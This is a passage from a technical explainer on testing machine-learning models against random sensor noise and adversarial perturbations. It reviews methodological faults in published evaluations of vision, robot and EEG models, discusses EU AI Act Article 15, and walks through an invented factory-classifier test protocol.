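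*RobustVLA* (2025) reports that small deviations on a physical robot, caused by miscalibrated motors, delays or unsteady communication, led to large failures later in the task because the training data rarely showed how to recover. *RobustVLA* trains its controller on the most harmful action perturbations it can find, and reports that this helped with the robot's ordinary faults. It also trains the controller to act consistently when images and instructions are disturbed, so the worst-case training may not account for the whole improvement.

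Good results under sensor noise don't guarantee good results under other changes to the camera. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), simulated sensor noise lowered the success rate of a controller called w²VLA by only 0.5 points, while three others lost 10.2, 14.8 and 20.4 points. But when the simulated camera moved, w²VLA's success rate fell by 78.8 points to 9.8%. Its movements depend on where things appear in the picture, which changes when the camera moves but not when noise is added.

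### Choosing between synthetic noise and real data

Synthetic noise takes little time or equipment to produce, and another laboratory can reproduce it exactly from the code and the random seed. A tester can also raise σ in small steps while keeping everything else unchanged, and so attribute the errors to the noise. Collecting ImageNet-ES required a purpose-built dark room, and with a one-second pause for each photograph, the pauses alone would take about 56 hours.

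Real photographs contain effects that nobody thought to simulate, but they also mix causes, and the re-shot prints show that some of those causes can come from the test itself. A sensible compromise is to measure a and b for the system's camera, add matching noise and any fixed faults to raw data, and then run the camera's own processing. A small set of real photographs taken at constant brightness can then show whether the simulation gives the right error rate. Simulation is a much poorer substitute for real photographs of fog or night, because the weak correlations in the driving study suggest that the standard corruptions miss much of what makes real scenes difficult.

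### Faults and attacks in EU law

The EU AI Act sets separate requirements for high-risk AI systems on accidental faults and deliberate attacks. Paragraph 4 of Article 15, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through backup systems. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against third parties who try to exploit weaknesses, and names adversarial examples. Tests with noise or missing channels are therefore relevant mainly to paragraph 4 and attack tests to paragraph 5, although the article prescribes no particular test for either. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. Neither paragraph applies yet. Under a 2026 amendment published on EUR-Lex, they apply from 2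 December 2027 to systems in listed uses, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The amendment also moved machinery to a group of products that Article 15 doesn't cover directly. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, only one of the technical standards requested for high-risk systems had appeared, and it concerns quality management.

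## How published evaluations combine the two tests

Article 15 of the EU AI Act prescribes no particular test, and researchers have no common standard, so each team decides how to combine noise and attacks. Several evaluations from 2025 and 2026 contain faults that make their results hard to interpret, though most of these faults are easy to avoid.

### Noise added after normalisation

Noise added after normalisation is weaker than noise with the same σ added to the original pixels. If a channel's standard deviation is 0.25, σ = 0.1 after normalisation is equivalent to σ = 0.025 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale.

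In *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) compared ordinary training with their own method, which confines each class to its own block of features in the network's last hidden layer. They used 100 ImageNet classes and added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 to normalised images. If the images were normalised with a standard deviation of 0.25, σ = 0.2 is equivalent to 0.05 in pixel units. The mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C is 0.08, so their curves cover only light noise.

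The paper also tests FGSM and PGD with a budget of 8/255, but doesn't state whether that budget is in pixel units. Noise with σ = 0.1 is about a fifth shorter than the attacker's longest possible perturbation if the budget is in pixel units, and more than three times as long if it is on the normalised scale.

The new method did better than ordinary training under noise and FGSM, but about the same under PGD. Part of its lead may come from higher accuracy on clean images. Samanta and colleagues trained both networks with 40% of the labels wrong, and a linear classifier fitted to the networks' features scored 80.5% on clean images for the new method and 76.2% for ordinary training. The paper also proves a robustness guarantee, but it holds only when changes to the features are limited, and a small change to an image can change the features a lot.

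A test can also be unrealistic if it alters the data after standardisation. Bindra halved the amplitude of brain recordings after standardising each one, and EEGNet's accuracy fell from 59.4% to 29.8%. If an amplifier halved the signal in real use, it would do so before standardisation, which would cancel the change.

The simplest remedy is to make normalisation the first layer of the model, as Kihara and colleagues did. Noise and attacks then both act on unnormalised pixel values, so models that normalise differently receive the same disturbance.

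### Comparing disturbances of different sizes

Bindra describes the accuracy losses from strong noise and missing channels as comparable to those from PGD, but doesn't state which norm the PGD budget uses. If it is L∞, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 had an L2 norm at least twice that of the PGD perturbation with a budget of 0.25. If it is L2, and a recording has about 22,000 values, the noise had an L2 norm about 300 times that of the perturbation.

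*RobustSeiz* (Mohammadi and Zarei, 2026) is a software framework for testing programs that find epileptic seizures in EEG recordings. Its noise and attack tests use different units. The noise test adds noise, measured in microvolts or relative to the signal's strength, to the raw signal and then runs the detector's own preprocessing. This order is realistic because a filter may remove some of the noise. The attacks change the normalised signal after preprocessing, and Mohammadi and Zarei acknowledge that the attack budgets have no calibrated equivalent in microvolts. Each set of results can still show how the detector responds as one disturbance grows, but comparing the two sets can't show whether attacks are worse than noise of equal size.

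### Attacks that stop too early

In *RobustSeiz*, PGD takes 10 steps of 0.01, so it can move each value by at most 0.1, but the budgets go up to 1.0. If the attack started from the clean recording, every budget from 0.1 up would give the same result.

The detector found 195 of 340 seizures in undisturbed recordings. Under the version of PGD meant to increase detections, it found 158 with a budget of 0.1 and 131 with a budget of 1.0, while false alarms fell from 20.3 to 8.7 a day. A random starting point would explain these changes. With a budget of 1.0, the attack would begin by adding random noise of up to 1.0 to each value and could then adjust each value by only 0.1. Strong white noise also made the detector miss more seizures and raise fewer false alarms, so the results for large budgets may mostly measure the effect of noise.

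The attacks may also have pushed the model in the wrong direction. The version meant to suppress detections raised the share of seizures found from 57% to between 95% and 100%, and false alarms from 16.7 a day to more than 240. A reversed sign in the code would explain this. Testers can catch such mistakes by checking that the attack raises the intended loss.

*Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* has a similar warning sign. The lowest MNIST accuracy for its MobileNet, a small network for mobile devices, was 10.2% under FGSM but 69.6% under PGD. PGD takes many steps and should do at least as well as FGSM, which takes one, so PGD probably failed here because of its settings or masked gradients. The paper doesn't give the number or size of PGD's steps.

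*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* shows how much the choice of attack matters even when an evaluation is done correctly. Its best network scored 50% under a one-step attack and 33% under AutoPGD, the self-adjusting form of PGD used in AutoAttack. The confidence interval for each score is only two or three points wide, but it reflects variation between measurements and doesn't include the error from using a weak attack.

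### Noise counted as an attack

The fine-tuning study calls its noise test a "white box attack", which affects its conclusions. It finds that MobileNet performs well on MNIST under almost all attacks, but this counts the noise test as an attack. MobileNet did best on that test, where its accuracy never fell below 90.1%, and it failed completely under one of the other two attacks.

### Tests that may not have run as intended

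The fine-tuning study tested noise strengths from 0.001 to 0.5 and reported only the lowest and highest accuracy over that range. On CIFAR-10, its ResNet-50 scored 92.4% on clean images but never more than 51.2% under noise. The weakest noise should have left accuracy almost unchanged, because 0.001 is only about a quarter of one brightness step on a 0-to-1 pixel scale. The evaluation code may have scaled or normalised the images differently from the training code, in which case the reported accuracies reflect that mismatch as well as the noise.

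The study's DenseNet also has the same results under noise as under FGSM, to two decimal places, on the data sets CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Two different tests would be very unlikely to agree this closely, so one set of results is probably a copy of the other.

In *RobustSeiz*, some disturbances appear not to have reached the detector. In the full run, the detector made exactly 195 detections and 16.7 false alarms a day both with no filter and with each of four different band-pass filters, which remove the lowest and highest frequencies. These filters can affect this detector, since in a smaller run on ten patients they multiplied the share of votes for "seizure" by roughly two to four.

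When Mohammadi and Zarei set two electrodes to zero, the detector found no seizures and raised no false alarms. They warn that removing channels can produce meaningless results for models that require a fixed set of electrodes. In the smaller run, the share of votes for "seizure" was between 3.0% and 3.7% in a group of tests that included lost electrodes, compared with 3.1% for undisturbed recordings. The zero detections may therefore come from software that rejected the input. Saving a few disturbed inputs just before they enter the network and measuring how much they differ from the originals would settle both questions.

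### Averages that hide the result

An average over several disturbances, such as the corruption mean in the ZACH-ViT study, can hide a failure under one of them. *RobustSeiz* includes a standard reporting form in which users average the lowest scores from all the noise tests, and then the highest. For the example detector, this gives a range of about 0.59 to 0.64 for the F1 score, which combines missed seizures and false alarms. The detector's F1 score under the strongest white noise was 0.52, well below that range.

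The F1 score combines missed seizures and false alarms into one number, so it can hide changes in each that a hospital would want to know about. Under the strongest impulse noise, the detector's F1 score fell only from 0.62 to 0.60, but the number of missed seizures rose from 145 to 174 and false alarms fell by half.

A column can also combine results from different models. *Neural Variability* lists attacks and corruptions together, but it sets one parameter to 2.0 for every attack and 0.5 for every corruption. That parameter appears to be the total amount of noise inside the network. If it is, the paper doesn't show that any one version of the network achieved both sets of scores.

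Testing at a single severity doesn't show where a model begins to fail. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* tests common corruptions only at severity 3 of 5. In Ford and colleagues' contrast test on CIFAR-10, a network trained on noise was 4 points behind an ordinary one at the mildest severity, 30 points behind at the middle one and 66 points behind at the strongest.

The severity curves in *Beyond Accuracy: Robustness, Interpretability and Expressiveness of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) are a better example to follow. They plot average accuracy against the strength of each disturbance, including white noise and missing channels, with a band showing the variation across ten data splits and a line showing the accuracy of random guessing.

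### Training on the test noise

Training on one kind of noise can also inflate the score on related kinds. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with σ up to 0.4. It reached 84.6% accuracy on shot noise, compared with 59.3% for an ordinary network. But its average accuracy over 15 corruptions was 74.7%, below the ordinary network's 76.3%. Testing only on noise would have shown a large gain.

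*Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) also uses noise as a defence. Its models train on noisy images, and at test time the researchers add a little Gaussian noise to the adversarial images to disrupt the attacker's changes. As with other randomised defences, a fair test needs an attack that averages gradients over random draws of the noise. The test also needs to add the same noise to clean images, because a deployed system can't detect which inputs an attacker has changed.

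### How the images were stored

Saving noisy test images as compressed files can change the result as much as the noise itself. Ford and colleagues applied severe Gaussian noise to ImageNet photographs in memory, and an Inception v3 network trained on noise classified 57% of them correctly. The same network scored 10% on the released ImageNet-C files, which store images with the same type of noise as compressed JPEGs. In one example, it labelled the uncompressed picture "space shuttle" with 99% confidence and the compressed one "submarine" with 52%, although people can hardly see a difference.

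The network had learned to cope with noise that was independent at every pixel, and JPEG's rounding within blocks left it with a different pattern. The effect is large enough to change conclusions about training:

| ImageNet corruption, average of five severities | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, in memory | 40.3% | 67.5% | +27.2 |
| Gaussian noise, JPEG files | 36.6% | 40.3% | +3.7 |
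| Fog, in memory | 60.0% | 54.0% | −6.0 |
| Fog, JPEG files | 52.4% | 52.3% | −0.1 |

A researcher using the compressed files would find that noise training helps slightly with noise and does no harm in fog. A researcher applying the corruptions in memory would find that it helps a lot with noise but clearly hurts performance in fog. CIFAR-10-C doesn't have this problem, because its files store the pixel values without compression.

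File formats can also erase an attack. Kihara and colleagues used budgets as small as 0.25/255, a quarter of one brightness step. Saving an image with a perturbation this small in an 8-bit format rounds every value back to the original, even without compression, so an attacker who can only submit 8-bit files can't use it. Evaluators should state the file format and, if the deployed system receives JPEG files, run both tests on images compressed the same way.

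### A worked protocol

An invented example shows how to avoid these faults. A factory's classifier sorts photographs of machine parts into ten types. The test set has 2,000 photographs, each a 32×32 colour image with pixel values from 0 to 1.

To check clean accuracy, the testers put normalisation inside the model and run the complete noise and attack code at zero strength. The model classifies 1,860 images (93.0%) correctly, the same as in the ordinary test, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.1 percentage points.

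**Curves on a common scale.** The evaluators photograph a still scene repeatedly and find that the camera's noise has a σ of about 0.04. They then test a model that was never trained on noise, using a range of Gaussian noise levels and a range of L2 budgets for PGD attacks, and report the size of both kinds of perturbation as an L2 norm.

| L2 length | Matching σ | Accuracy in noise | Accuracy under PGD |
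|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| 0.25 | 0.0045 | 92.9% | 62.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.009 | 92.7% | 31.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.018 | 92.1% | 4.1% |
| 2.2 | 0.04 (the camera) | 90.6% | 0% |
| 4.4 | 0.08 | 83.1% | 0% |
| 8.9 | 0.16 | 55.4% | 0% |

At a perturbation length of 0.5, noise lowers accuracy by 0.3 points and PGD lowers it by 62. Because the lengths are equal, the difference comes from the attacker's choice of direction. The row for the camera instead shows how much accuracy the factory should expect to lose to ordinary sensor noise.

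The testers check the attack by running it with more steps and restarts. With a budget of 0.5, accuracy is 38.2% after 10 steps of PGD, 31.4% after 50, and 31.0% after 200 steps with five restarts, so it has nearly stopped changing. Accuracy falls to zero as the budget grows. The testers also run a gradient-free attack in case the gradients are misleading.

At σ = 0.04, the testers draw 20 noisy copies of each of the 2,000 images, or 40,000 in total. Because copies of the same image aren't independent trials, the testers calculate the share of correct copies for each image and use those 2,000 shares to compute the confidence interval. The interval is ±1.1 points, compared with ±0.3 if they had treated all 40,000 copies as independent.

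To measure the loss from noise, they subtract each image's share of correct results under noise from its clean result (1 or 0), then average the differences. The average loss is 2.4 points, plus or minus 0.6. This interval is narrower because some images are hard with or without noise, and the subtraction removes much of that variation. The EEG study shows the same advantage. Across Bindra's nine people, the standard deviation was 16.7 points for clean accuracy but only 5.8 for the loss under PGD with a budget of 0.25.

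Overall accuracy can stay similar while many individual labels change. In Bindra's test with σ = 0.1, accuracy fell by only 2.7 points, but the network changed its label on 16% of recordings, because some wrong labels became right or changed to other wrong ones. The factory's testers therefore compare failures under PGD with a budget of 0.5 and under noise with σ = 0.04 image by image, using the 1,860 images that the model classifies correctly when clean.

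| | Correct under PGD | Wrong under PGD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in all 20 noise draws | 614 | 1,066 | 1,680 |
| Wrong in at least one draw | 6 | 174 | 180 |
| Total | 620 | 1,240 | 1,860 |

If the two kinds of failure were unrelated, about 120 images would fail both tests. In fact 174 do, so most images that fail in noise have an error nearby. The 1,066 images in the top row have nearby errors that 20 noise draws didn't reveal.

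Six images failed only in noise. By the half-space formula, an error rate of one in 20 at σ = 0.04 puts the nearest error at a distance of about 0.07, well inside the attack's budget. The noisy copies themselves lie outside the budget, so they don't prove that PGD missed anything. The testers run a longer attack on the six images and find errors within 0.5 for four of them, which lowers accuracy under attack from 31.0% to 30.8%. The formula assumes a flat boundary, which may not hold near the other two.

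The testers report an average accuracy of 90.6% at the camera's noise level, and that 84.0% of images were correct in all 20 noise draws. The second figure would fall with more draws, so they state how many they used. They also set each colour channel to zero in turn, as happens when a channel fails on this camera. Accuracy is 78% without red, 64% without green and 86% without blue. The mean is 76%, the worst case is 64%, and 57% of images are correct whichever channel is lost. The factory can use the 64% figure to decide whether to install a detector for a failed green channel.

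### Reading the four outcomes

Whether a result is strong or weak depends on what it is compared with. A sensible reference is an ordinarily trained model of the same design, tested at the same corruption severities and attack budgets, with both models' clean accuracy listed beside the results.

| Noise | Attack | What it may mean | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | The model resists both disturbances, or the noise was mild and the attack failed | Run more attack steps, a gradient-free attack and larger budgets; test other noise and missing channels |
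| Strong | Weak | Errors lie close to the inputs but fill little of the space around them, as often happens after noise training | Find out whether anyone could choose the inputs; test noise that the model hasn't trained on |
| Weak | Strong | The noise was much larger than the attack budget, the model resists only small changes, or its gradients are masked | Match the sizes; compare failures image by image; run a gradient-free attack |
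| Weak | Weak | The model is fragile, or the test code is faulty | Run the code at zero strength; check units, normalisation and file format; try milder settings |

The factory's classifier loses little accuracy to its camera's noise but nearly all of it to an attacker with a budget of 1.0, so it is closest to the second row. The missing green channel is probably the more urgent problem if the camera feeds the classifier directly and nobody outside can alter the images, but the attack result matters more if customers can upload their own photographs.

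The third row is the easiest to misread. The adversarially trained MNIST network belongs there because it really did resist small changes. Several published defences would have appeared in the same row only because the attacks used to test them were too weak. A stronger attack can distinguish these cases when the two scores alone can't.
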